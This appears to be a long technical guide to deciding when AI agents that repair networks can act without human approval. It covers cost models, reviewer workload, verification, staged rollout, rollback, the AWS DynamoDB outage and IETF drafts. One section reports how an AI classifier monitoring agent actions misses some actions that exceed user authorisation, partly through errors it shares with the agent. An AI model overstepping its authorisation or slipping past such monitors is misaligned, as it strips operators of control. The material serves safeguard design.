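Forty tests are enough to distinguish a team that catches most harmful requests from one that catches few, but not to detect a small improvement. To have a good chance of showing that a new approval screen raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the team would need about 290 tests before the change and 290 after it. With 40 before and 40 after, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as from 50% to 80%. The result for routing changes doesn't apply to access point restarts, which need separate tests. Restart requests are more frequent and look more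 alike, so approvers may read them less carefully.

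## Weighing delay against the harm prevented

To decide whether human approval is worthwhile, a team needs to know how often the agent proposes harmful actions, how much damage those actions would do, what share of them reviewers catch, and how much harm comes from delaying sound repairs.

### The test in words and symbols

Approval pays if the harm it prevents is worth more than the reviewers' time and the delay. The comparison uses six quantities:

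- p is the chance that a proposal is harmful.
- c is the catch rate.
- L is the average loss if a harmful action runs.
- h is the cost of reviewing one request.
- d is the delay that approval adds, in minutes.
- u is the cost of each minute that a sound repair waits.

A share p of proposals is harmful, reviewers block a share c of those, and each block avoids a loss of L. On average, approval therefore prevents p × c × L per proposal. Review costs h every time. The delay costs d × u, but only for the sound repairs, which are a share 1 − p of the total. Approval pays when

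```
p × c × L  >  h + (1 − p) × d × u
```

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives almost the same rule for people who check what software has read from a document. That rule leaves out delay, though the paper mentions that a fuller model might need to include queues. Delay matters more in operations, because a network fault keeps costing money until somebody repairs it.

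Reviewers also reject some sound repairs. If they reject a share f of them, and each rejection causes a loss of r, the right-hand side becomes h + (1 − p) × (d × u + f × r). *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) similarly counts both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. When harmful proposals are rare, wrong rejections can far outnumber wrong approvals. Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposals are harmful, and a reviewer correctly judges 95% of the harmful ones and 95% of the sound ones. She approves 5 harmful proposals and rejects 495 sound ones.

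### Two invented cases

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Access point restart | Routing policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a proposal is harmful (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if a harmful action runs (L) | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of review (h) | $5 | $50 |
| Delay (d) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost per minute of delay (u) | $2 | $200 |
| **Harm prevented per proposal** | **$10** | **$10,000** |
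| **Cost of approval per proposal** | **about $35** | **about $3,020** |

For the restart, approval prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10 of loss and costs $5 + 0.99 × 15 × $2 = $34.70. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $20 of loss. Most of the cost comes from waiting, so at the same catch rate, approval would prevent more loss than it costs if an engineer always answered within two and a half minutes.

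For the routing change, the harm that approval prevents is more than three times the cost of approval. Wrong rejections don't change the result for either repair unless they are common. If approvers reject 5% of sound repairs and each rejection prolongs the fault by an hour, the cost of approval rises by about $6 for the restart and $594 for the routing change.

The value of p is usually the hardest to find, so it helps to know how high it must be before approval pays. Setting the two sides of the test equal and solving for p gives

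```
break-even p = (h + d × u) / (c × L + d × u)

restart:         (5 + 30) / (1,000 + 30)             = 3.4%
routing change:  (50 + 3,000) / (1,000,000 + 3,000)  = 0.3%
```

Human approval of restarts is worth the delay only if more than about one proposal in 29 is harmful. For routing changes the threshold is about one in 330, and a team would need far more clean runs to show that its rate of harmful proposals is below that.

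The team must use the same definition of "harmful" for p and L. Malik reports that fewer than 5% of the repairs made by the Azure network's agents were unnecessary, and that none of these had an effect customers could see. A needless restart usually disconnects a few people for a minute or two, so the L that matches a p of 5% would be much lower than $2,000. Putting $2,000 into the formula with that p would make approval of restarts look worthwhile when it might not be.

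Software can apply the break-even once someone supplies the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed another AI's drafts. Its instructions listed 27 minutes for a full check and 600 minutes for an undetected error, so checking everything saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. When given the true rate, the model nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched close to the break-even. An operations team has to estimate its own error rate.

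### A low catch rate is a reason to improve review first

Testers hired by Anthropic blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the catch rate for routing changes fell to that level, approval would prevent $2,720 of loss per proposal but cost $3,020, so under the formula, it should be removed. But removing it would save only $300 per proposal and leave a far larger expected loss in place, as the next table shows.

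| Arrangement for routing changes | Expected loss that remains | Cost of approval | Total per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Approval, catch rate 13.6% | $17,280 | $3,020 | $20,300 |
| Approval, catch rate 50% | $10,000 | $3,020 | $13,020 |
| Approval, catch rate 70% | $6,000 | $3,020 | $9,020 |

Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% is worth $7,280 per proposal, about 24 times as much as removing approval. An automatic check that blocked half of the harmful changes within seconds would bring the total down to about $10,000 without any approval. The team could then work out whether human review prevented enough additional harm to justify the wait. Faster answers would also help. Even at a 13.6% catch rate, approval would again save more than it costs if the delay fell from 15 minutes to 13.

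The break-even catch rate for the routing change is about 15%. A team can check whether its approvers exceed that rate with 40 test requests. If they block at least 11, the whole 95% interval for their catch rate lies above 15%. The team doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 55% or 82%, because approval is worth the delay at either rate.

*READY or Not* (2026) fixes how reliable the whole system must be and calculates how much human review that takes. When the assumed success rate of reviewers fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Worse reviewers therefore mean more review if the aim is to meet a fixed standard of reliability, but they can mean less if the aim is the lowest cost. A team should decide which aim applies before it calculates how much review it needs.

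The formula also assumes that the change is worth making. With approval and a 50% catch rate, each routing proposal costs an expected $13,020. The fault costs $200 a minute, so waiting an hour costs $12,000. If provider A is likely to repair its own network within the hour, waiting is cheaper than the agent's repair, with or without approval.

### What an average leaves out

**Rare, very large losses.** Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful routing changes cost $1 million each and the other costs $101 million. The average is $2 million, as in the example. With 1,000 proposals a year, of which 10 are harmful, the $101 million loss happens about once a decade. A team that estimates L from a single year's incidents would probably get $1 million and not realize that this is too low. If reviewers also miss the kind of change that causes the largest loss, approval prevents about $4,950 of expected loss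 per proposal instead of $10,000.

In *From Reactive to Autonomous*, Malik (2026) criticises organisations for "worst-case fixation", meaning that they judge AI by its worst possible failure instead of its expected value. This is a fair criticism of a company that won't let an agent restart an access point. It is much weaker for a change that could bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't benefit from good average results. Where such changes are possible, it makes sense to set a maximum acceptable loss first and use expected value only for actions whose possible losses stay below it.

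**Harm to other people.** An operator's own accounts show lost sales, wages and contract penalties, but not what happened to customers who couldn't call an ambulance during the Rogers outage. Those customers had no say in how Rogers approved its changes. Harm to others can count for or against requiring approval, since a hospital's patients may suffer from a bad change or from a repair that is delayed awaiting approval. Where lives are at stake, the people responsible for safety should set the limits on both risk and delay, and the team should not price the harm in dollars per minute.

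Approval makes a named person accountable for a decision, a benefit the formula doesn't count. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of research on network agents, warns that approval can fail when it is unclear who is responsible for it. The survey recommends recording the engineer on call, the engineer's authority over the affected systems and who is responsible after an incident. Approving every action is a slow way to establish accountability, and an engineer with 100 requests in a shift can't fairly be held accountable for each one. A manager who authorises a class of action can be accountable for it with almost no delay to each repair.

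The formula treats proposals as independent, but an agent that misreads one sensor may act on the same mistake all night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models harm per action as growing when people review a smaller share of actions, because unreviewed errors feed into later ones. In one example with illustrative numbers, the harm from an unreviewed action starts at a third of the cost of review, yet the lowest-cost arrangement still has people review about a fifth of the actions. For access points, requiring approval only for the third restart of the same device in a day might have a similar result.

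### How many requests people can review

At five minutes each, 3,000 approval requests a day take 250 hours to review. That would require more than 31 people reviewing for full eight-hour shifts without breaks. The Azure network had about 3,000 incidents a day before Malik's team introduced its agents, so that volume of requests is realistic for a very large operator.

Reviewers also need spare time, because requests don't arrive evenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output. The average wait before a review starts is

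```
wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × variability × average review time
```

The busy share is the fraction of working time spent on reviews. The variability factor is ½ if every review takes equally long, and higher if some take much longer than others. Suppose one engineer answers requests, reviews take five minutes on average, and their lengths vary enough to make the factor 1. In the next table, the delay is the wait plus the review, and the last column applies that delay to the invented routing change.

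| Requests per hour | Busy share | Average delay | Cost of approval for a routing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | $2,030 |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | $3,020 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | $5,990 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | $11,930 |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 doubles the delay, and approval of the routing change now costs more than the $10,000 in harm it prevents. The routing change is as dangerous as before, so the team should keep requiring approval for it, but either move routing requests to the front of the queue or stop requiring approval for restarts. If 4 of the 10 requests an hour are restarts, removing them cuts the average delay for everything else from 30 minutes to 10. The calculation for a single restart leaves out this saving, so it understates the case for letting restarts run without approval.

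Overloaded reviewers can also catch a smaller share of dangerous actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request. When the system sent all 125 proposed actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% that an automatic filter rated riskiest, 42% got through. These results depend on the fatigue Turan assumed, and nobody has measured how network engineers' reliability actually changes as requests accumulate. The survey of network agents found no study devoted mainly to how people perform over time alongside a working agent.

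*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. If the load goes over the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An operator should decide in advance which of these responses to use.

### Nights, large incidents and faults that can't wait

The values of d and u change over the day. If an access point fails in an empty office at two in the morning, a restart request can go unanswered until eight with little harm, but a customer website that is down loses money at any hour. If approving a routing change means waking an engineer, the delay might rise to 30 minutes and the cost of review to $150, which brings the cost of approval to about $6,090. Approval then saves money only if the catch rate is above 30%, and someone who has just woken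 up may not reach that.

Approval requests can also sit unnoticed overnight. Four of the five agent tools tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) wait indefinitely for an answer. Teams using such a tool need to add their own reminders and escalation.

During a large incident, many requests arrive at once, when engineers are busiest. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that sensible reviewers will then check less, because each minute spent on one request delays all the others. In a worked example, when risky proposals became more common, the chance of error above which reviewers examined a proposal rose from about 11% to 33%. The numbers are illustrative, but the prediction is worrying because it doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy or biased.

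Grouping requests reduces this pressure. If a failed switch takes 40 access points offline, the agent may propose 40 restarts, none of which would help. A single request that lists the 40 access points and their shared switch takes less time to review and makes the real fault easier to see.

Waiting for approval can be the greater danger. The formula adds the same amount for every minute of delay, but a disk that fills up in 20 minutes does no harm for the first 19 and then stops the database. Malik notes that network faults can spread within seconds, while people take minutes or hours to respond. In October 2013, a faulty part in a switch at Facebook, now Meta, dropped traffic, which quickly moved to other equipment. The web and cache servers couldn't handle the surge, and 2.4% of requests failed. Service was back to normal five minutes after the fault began, so a 15-minute approval would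 have come too late to help.

For faults like this, managers can authorise a limited first response in advance, such as taking one faulty link out of service when its partner is healthy. The agent can then contain the damage at once, while the full repair still needs approval. Other faults clear up by themselves, so the delay does less harm than d × u.

### What faster repair has gained in practice

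*A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2013 fault and has some of the clearest figures on repair without case-by-case approval. In April 2018, Facebook's repair software, which was ordinary automation and not an AI agent, handled faults on three kinds of device.

| Device | Share of faults repaired | Average wait | Average repair time |
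|---|---|---|---|
| Core devices, which connect data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |
| Fabric switches, which connect groups of racks | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
| Rack switches, which connect servers in one rack | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |

Half of the repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again. The success rates are a little high, since at least 8.5% of the repairs involved only gathering details and calling in a technician.

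Repairs waited because the software put off those that engineers had given a lower priority, not because they needed approval. A 15-minute approval would have added about 1% to a rack switch's wait for repair, but it would have made a core device's wait almost five times as long. Before a team removes approval to save time, it should check whether the repair would then run immediately or just wait for something else.

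More recent results show large gains, but it is unclear how much came from removing approval. Malik reports that at Azure, the average time to resolve common incidents fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes when agents resolved them alone. The earlier process was mostly manual work and scripts, not an agent waiting for approval, and the agents may have handled the easier incidents. Adding a 15-minute approval to each repair would have brought the average to 20 minutes, still about 30 times faster than before.

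*Diviner* (2026) reports on an agent that investigates the causes of faults in large-scale infrastructure. When the agent helped with an incident, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter. The agent typically produced its first useful hypothesis in 7 minutes and its final conclusion in 15, and its own alerts often gave it about half an hour's head start. These figures don't separate out the time spent waiting for approval, but they suggest that faster diagnosis can save a lot of time while people keep control of the repair.

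Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that, when coding, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions if a classifier replaces most requests for approval. The figure comes from the vendor and measures how often people have to step in, not how soon the work is finished. Many uses of agents aren't urgent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 15 of 20 detailed case studies involved work that could tolerate long processing times, and 7 of those 15 included human review.

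An operator can measure its approval delay by recording when the agent submits a request, when a reviewer opens it, when the reviewer decides, and when the repair starts and finishes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. If most of the delay comes before anyone opens the request, better alerts or another person on call will shorten it. If most of it comes after, the request may be too hard to read, and the reviewer may be looking for evidence that the agent should have included.

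## Adding automatic checks, staged rollout and rollback

Faster review makes approval less of a burden, but to remove approval altogether, a team needs other safeguards that stop harmful actions or limit the damage. Engineers developed most of these for ordinary automation, and there is less evidence on how well they work with AI agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations.

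Suppose the hospital group from the earlier firewall example replaces its central monitoring server. Twelve firewalls in its data centre each protect 40 servers. Each firewall needs a new rule before the new monitoring server, at 10.20.0.5, can collect readings from the servers behind it through port 9100. The old monitoring server keeps running in the meantime. Two firewalls protect systems connected to medical devices, so engineers will change those themselves. The group wants its agent to change the other ten without asking for approval.

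### Narrow credentials and written rules

The executor, the program that holds the login details, needs an account that can add rules to these ten firewalls until the job is done. The account doesn't need permission to create administrators, install firmware or log in to the other two firewalls.

Some devices allow finer limits. *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) would require that operators be able to choose which parts of a device's configuration an agent may read or change. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Older firewalls may offer only a full administrator account. The executor then has to refuse every other kind of command itself, so a bug in it is more dangerous.

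Next, a separate program compares the agent's exact commands with a written policy. For this job, the policy could be:

```
allow the change only if
  action       = add one rule; edit or remove none
  source       = 10.20.0.5
  destination  = the 40 servers behind this firewall
  port         = TCP 9100
  firewall     = one of the ten on the approved list
```

If the agent writes 10.20.0.0/24 as the source, the program rejects the change because it would open the port to all 256 addresses that begin with 10.20.0.

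The policy should also protect the connections that engineers use to manage the firewalls. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026), another IETF draft, would forbid an agent acting without approval to change management interfaces or their access rules. It would also forbid changes to routing policies, so request 4127 would stay with a person.

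Ma and colleagues object that fixed rules assume somebody can predict every way an agent might fail. This is a stronger objection to a list of forbidden actions than to a list of allowed ones, because the latter blocks anything new. But an allowed action can still do harm in circumstances nobody considered, and a correctly written firewall rule can have the wrong effect because of other rules on the same firewall.

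### Calculating what the change would do

Network verification calculates how a change would affect traffic across the network. Batfish, an open-source tool that Ari Fogel and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this from the devices' configuration files, without sending any traffic.

Manufacturers use different configuration languages, so Batfish first translates the files into one common model. It then simulates the routers exchanging route information until their selected routes stop changing. The result is a predicted forwarding table for each device, listing where it would send packets for each destination.

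Finally, Batfish follows packets through these tables and the firewall rules. A packet's source address, destination address and two port numbers can combine in about 2⁹⁶ ways, too many to try one at a time, so Batfish works with sets of packets. For example, it might start with every packet from 10.20.0.0/24 to the servers behind the first firewall. At each device, the routes and rules split the set into packets that continue and packets that stop. The packets left at the end can reach the servers.

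The hospital group runs the calculation with and without the new rule, then compares the results.

| Proposed rule | Connections that become possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | From 10.20.0.5 to port 9100 on the 40 servers | Continue |
| Source written as 10.20.0.0/24 | The same, and also from 255 other addresses | Reject |
| Correct, but placed below a rule that blocks everything | None | Reject |

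A check against the written policy would not catch the mistake in the last row. This firewall goes through its rules from the top and applies the first match, so the new rule would never take effect.

Batfish works from the files it receives, so if it uses last night's copies and an engineer changed a firewall this morning, its answer won't account for the change. It also can't fully model commands it doesn't recognise. It reports many of these, and a team should treat such a report as a failed check until somebody has looked at it. For routes learned from other companies' networks, the team has to supply the data or make an assumption.

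Batfish predicts the state the network settles into, so it can also miss a brief interruption before then. It doesn't predict congestion, failing hardware or most bugs in a manufacturer's software, and it can't check whether the monitoring program on a server is running and will answer on port 9100.

### Trying the change in a digital twin

A digital twin is a software copy of the network. The most useful kind here runs the manufacturer's real firewall software on virtual machines. The executor loads the current configurations, applies the agent's exact commands and opens a connection from a virtual monitoring server. It then tries a connection that the firewall should refuse. Finally, it tests the rollback by undoing the change and comparing the configuration with the original.

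A trial like this can expose a software bug that Batfish would miss, but it covers only the connections somebody thought to test, whereas verification covers every combination of addresses and ports within its model. The two methods complement each other, but a small team may not be able to afford a twin.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations*, propose giving agents a digital twin of the network in which to test and improve their plans before changing the real one. Trials in this "risk-free environment", as they call it, can't harm the real network, but a change that works in the twin can still fail in the data centre, where the traffic is heavier and the hardware is older. The twin also goes out of date unless something keeps copying the real network's changes into it.

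### Using an AI reviewer in place of a person

A calculation can show what a change would do, but not whether anyone wanted it. Some systems leave that judgement to an AI reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 design of one such reviewer, a classifier that Anthropic later compared with hired testers.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. Most others go through one or two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no, and its instructions are to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the action in the second stage, reasoning step by step, and may allow it.

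Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. A network team could instead send everything the first stage blocks to an engineer. If an agent made 50 changes a week and the rates stayed the same, the engineer would get about four ordinary requests a week.

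Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is about nine. The formula used for the 40 test requests gives a plausible range of 9% to 30% for the true rate among similar actions. The range for the 0.4% is much narrower, at about 0.3% to 0.5%.

Testing more actions like these 52 would narrow the range but wouldn't make the sample representative. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. These were also coding sessions, where a firewall change would be unusual. The classifier did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, missing 5.7%. Those attempts were a different kind of action, but the gap is a reason not to rely only on artificial tests.

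In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A ticket that asks the hospital's agent to "get monitoring working again" could cause the same confusion. An approval that names the source, port and firewalls leaves the classifier less to interpret.

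The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the data the agent has read. Anthropic found that adding this material made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. Without it, though, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. In the hospital example, it couldn't confirm that 10.20.0.5 is the new monitoring server, so a program should look that up in the equipment inventory.

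A reviewer that resembles the agent may share its errors. Two models trained on much the same text could both misread a command that replaces a list of rules as one that adds to it. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful proposals come from such shared errors and the reviewer misses them all. If it also misses 10% of the other 80, it misses 28 in total. A test that included no shared errors would show a miss rate of 10% instead of 28%.

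Anthropic's 17% includes some errors that the agent and the classifier shared because both were Claude models, but only those that people noticed. A reviewer model from another company may help, though it was probably trained on some of the same text. Batfish is more independent because it calculates its answer from the configuration files. Whichever reviewer a team chooses, the team should include the agent's past mistakes when testing it.

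When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code's agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve a person. For changes to a live firewall, calling an engineer after the first block would be more sensible.

### Limiting the damage while changes run

A change that passes every check may still be wrong, so the executor should make changes slowly and in small numbers. Smith and Palin propose these limits for an agent that acts without approval:

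| Limit | Default | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per hour, across all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs to one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |

With the default, the ten firewalls would take more than an hour. Rate limits stop an agent from repeating the same mistake a hundred times before anyone notices, though they don't identify bad actions. Smith and Palin require the agent to count actions from its audit log, so restarting the agent doesn't reset the count.

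They also allow only one target per action and forbid repairs in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Adding the ten new rules would meet the second condition because each rule works without the others. A person would have to approve removing the old monitoring server's rules, because that is safe only if the new rules work.

Many firewalls run in pairs and copy their configuration to each other, so a mistake on one reaches its partner within seconds. When rolling out changes one device at a time, the group should count such a pair as a single device, and it can't rely on the partner to take over after a bad change.

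In a staged rollout, the executor changes a few devices, checks the results and continues only if they are good. For the hospital group, the stages could be:

1. One firewall that protects test servers, followed by a 30-minute wait.
2. Three firewalls that protect different kinds of system, followed by a wait until the next morning.
3. The remaining six.

If the rule breaks something in the first stage, the fault affects 40 servers instead of 400. The longer wait lets the nightly backups run, because a fault that affects only backups would not appear in half an hour. Staging doesn't help if the first firewall is unlike the others, or if the harm is invisible.

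The executor also needs rules for when not to start a repair. Smith and Palin would stop all repairs while the network is already finding new routes after a fault, because another change could make it less stable. They would also stop repairs if the agent can't reach anyone to report what it has done.

### Health checks and rollback

Before each change, the executor saves the firewall's configuration. If it can't, Smith and Palin require it to leave the firewall alone. After the change, a program other than the agent should check that:

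- the new monitoring server receives readings from all 40 servers
- the firewall refuses a connection from another address, such as 10.20.0.77
- other traffic through the firewall has not fallen, and errors have not risen
- an engineer can open a new management connection.

The second check is easy to forget. A rule that allows too much doesn't stop services from working, so a team that tests only whether they work will miss the problem. Smith and Palin require fresh readings for these checks, and automatic rollback if the original problem hasn't improved or anything is worse.

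Ordinary rollback needs a working connection to the device, which a bad firewall rule can cut off. A confirmed commit avoids this problem because the firewall applies the new configuration temporarily and restores the old one unless the executor confirms the change before a timer runs out. In NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, the timer is ten minutes by default. The device also restores the old configuration if the connection that made the change closes before the change is confirmed, unless the executor requested otherwise. Not every firewall supports confirmed commits.

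For the first firewall, the executor might apply the rule at 10:20 with a five-minute timer, finish the checks at 10:23 and confirm. If the rule had blocked management access, no confirmation could arrive and the firewall would undo the change at 10:25. The executor must make its checks over a new connection, because some firewalls let an existing one continue even when a new rule would block it. It should confirm only after the checks pass, because a script that confirms automatically after two minutes could keep a faulty rule in place.

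Problems that appear later need an ordinary rollback, and the team has to choose how much to undo. Ma and colleagues distinguish three levels: a single step, a whole task, and all the related tasks from one conversation with the agent. In the hospital's case, undoing the step would remove the rule from one firewall, and undoing the task would remove it from all ten. Undoing all the related tasks would also reverse anything else the agent had changed while investigating the missing readings. This makes sense if the whole investigation was mistaken, but it could also remove useful repairs.

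Rollback restores settings, and some harm remains afterwards.

| Action | What rollback leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Opening a port too widely | Data that somebody copied and passwords that somebody saw |
| Blocking traffic by mistake | Half-finished transactions and alarms that never arrived |
| Restarting a device | The loss of whatever was in its memory, including evidence of the fault |
| Deleting data | The loss of everything since the last usable backup |
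| Sending a log to another company | The company's copy |

Rollback isn't a safeguard against these kinds of harm, so a team has to prevent them with permissions and checks before execution. If those aren't good enough, the team should keep the approval step.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An AWS failure in October 2025 showed that the result of an automatic check can be out of date by the time a program relies on it. The failure began in ordinary automation that did not use generative AI.

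AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains what went wrong with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Software finds DynamoDB through DNS. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers (systems that spread requests across servers) should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put new plans into DNS, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

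1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It was, so the Enactor began updating DynamoDB's DNS entries one by one.
2. This took unusually long. In the meantime, the Planner wrote many newer plans and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached the main entry for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start.
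4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

The entry became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, so software could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the DNS data by 2:25 a.m., but disruption to other services lasted until that afternoon.

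Human approval would probably not have prevented this. Anyone who reviewed the old plan when the first Enactor started would have seen a valid plan that was newer than the one in use. AWS also maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like DynamoDB, far too many for people to approve every update.

The hospital's agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose Batfish checks the rule at 10:00 against version 47 of a firewall's configuration, and an engineer changes the firewall at 10:12. When the agent applies the rule at 10:20, the result from Batfish is out of date. Ma and colleagues would require an agent to check that its information is fresh, but this isn't enough by itself, since the Enactor's information was fresh when it checked. Repeating the check at 10:19 would shorten the gap, but the configuration could still change before 10:20.

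The safest method is to make the check and the change a single step. The executor sends the rule with the version number it expects, 47, and the firewall rejects the rule if its configuration is on any other version. On a device without this feature, the executor can lock the configuration against other edits, check the version, make the change and release the lock.

Rollback can also overwrite newer work. If the executor restores the whole configuration it saved at 10:20, it deletes any rule an engineer added at 10:40. The executor should remove only its own rule, after checking that nothing else now depends on that rule.

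AWS's means of recovery failed as well. Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, explained why in a talk, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated transcript posted by Kazuya. Each update saved a pointer to the previously active plan so that operators could go back to it. With the active plan deleted, there was nothing to point to, and the software couldn't handle that. No Enactor could apply another plan until people intervened. Many of the recovery tools relied on the Enactor too. A team should therefore practise rollback with the executor switched off and the device already in a broken state.

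Health checks caused further trouble the next morning. The system that checks AWS's network load balancers was using new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed on healthy equipment. Automatic failover then took working capacity out of service until engineers switched failover off at 9:36. AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove through failover. The hospital group needs a similar limit for its rollbacks. If the health checks fail on all ten firewalls at once, including those the agent hasn't touched, the checking program is more likely to be at fault than the firewalls, and the executor should pause and call an engineer.

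After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had corrected the fault. It could do so because DynamoDB keeps working for some time with its existing DNS entries. Before a team removes approval, it should make sure it can stop its agent in the same way, without undoing the agent's earlier work or leaving a change half-finished.

### IETF drafts on network agents

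Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. Each version is valid for at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. The drafts on agents come largely from people at companies that make or run networks. They are useful as lists of safeguards to consider, but publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses them.

*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the present methods for interrupting agents, rolling back their work and calling in a person "highly immature". It also warns that several agents can each make a correct change and together cause a serious failure. A check that examines one change at a time can miss this. Ma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the problem statement, answer with a list of requirements, including an emergency stop that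 works even when the agent no longer responds.

The document closest to publication is *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management*, by François, Clemm and colleagues (2026). They observe that operators still rely mostly on fixed procedures that they define in advance. They argue that machine learning is not widely used to run real networks because its results are less predictable.

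| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Requirements for supervising agents | Individual draft; July version expires in January 2027 |
| Wu and colleagues | Problems in supervising agents | Individual draft; expires in January 2027 |
| Wu and colleagues | Agents with a digital twin | Draft; August version expires in March 2027 |
| Smith and Palin | Limits on agents that act without approval | March version; expiry date has passed |
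| François and colleagues | Research challenges | Agreed by a research group; awaiting author input before publication, as of 20 October 2026 |

François and colleagues wrote their document in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation for research, and it is not a candidate for any level of internet standard.

Three other drafts cover related subjects. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Network Management Agent Concept*, define how an agent should work with the controllers that already manage a network. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Motivations and Problem Statement of Agentic AI for network management*, argue for common standards. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The requirements of Agent Lifecycle Management*, cover an agent's life from registration to retirement. They mark their draft as intended for the standards track, but that is only their own aim. A vendor's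 claim that its agent follows one of these drafts does not mean that the agent meets an IETF standard.

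## Gathering evidence that approval can be removed

Checks, staging and rollback limit the damage from a wrong action, but a team still needs to know how often the agent proposes one. With the invented figures used earlier, approval stops being worthwhile once fewer than 3.4% of restart proposals, or 0.3% of routing proposals, are harmful. Four sources of evidence can help a team estimate how often its own agent's proposals are harmful.

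| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether a model can do this kind of work, and how it tends to fail | How often it will fail on this team's network |
| Replay of past incidents | Whether the agent can diagnose faults the team has had, including rare ones | What its repair would have done |
| Shadow mode | How its proposals compare with what engineers do about current faults | The outcome of a proposal that nobody carried out |
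| Approved live actions | What its repairs do to the real network | What would have happened without the approver |

### Current benchmark results

IBM researchers and colleagues published ITBench, a set of 94 IT tasks, in 2025. Early agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks about keeping services running, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs its own version, ITBench-AA, in which the agent receives saved data from a failed Kubernetes system and has to name the components responsible, but doesn't repair anything. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the test launched in May 2026. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%.

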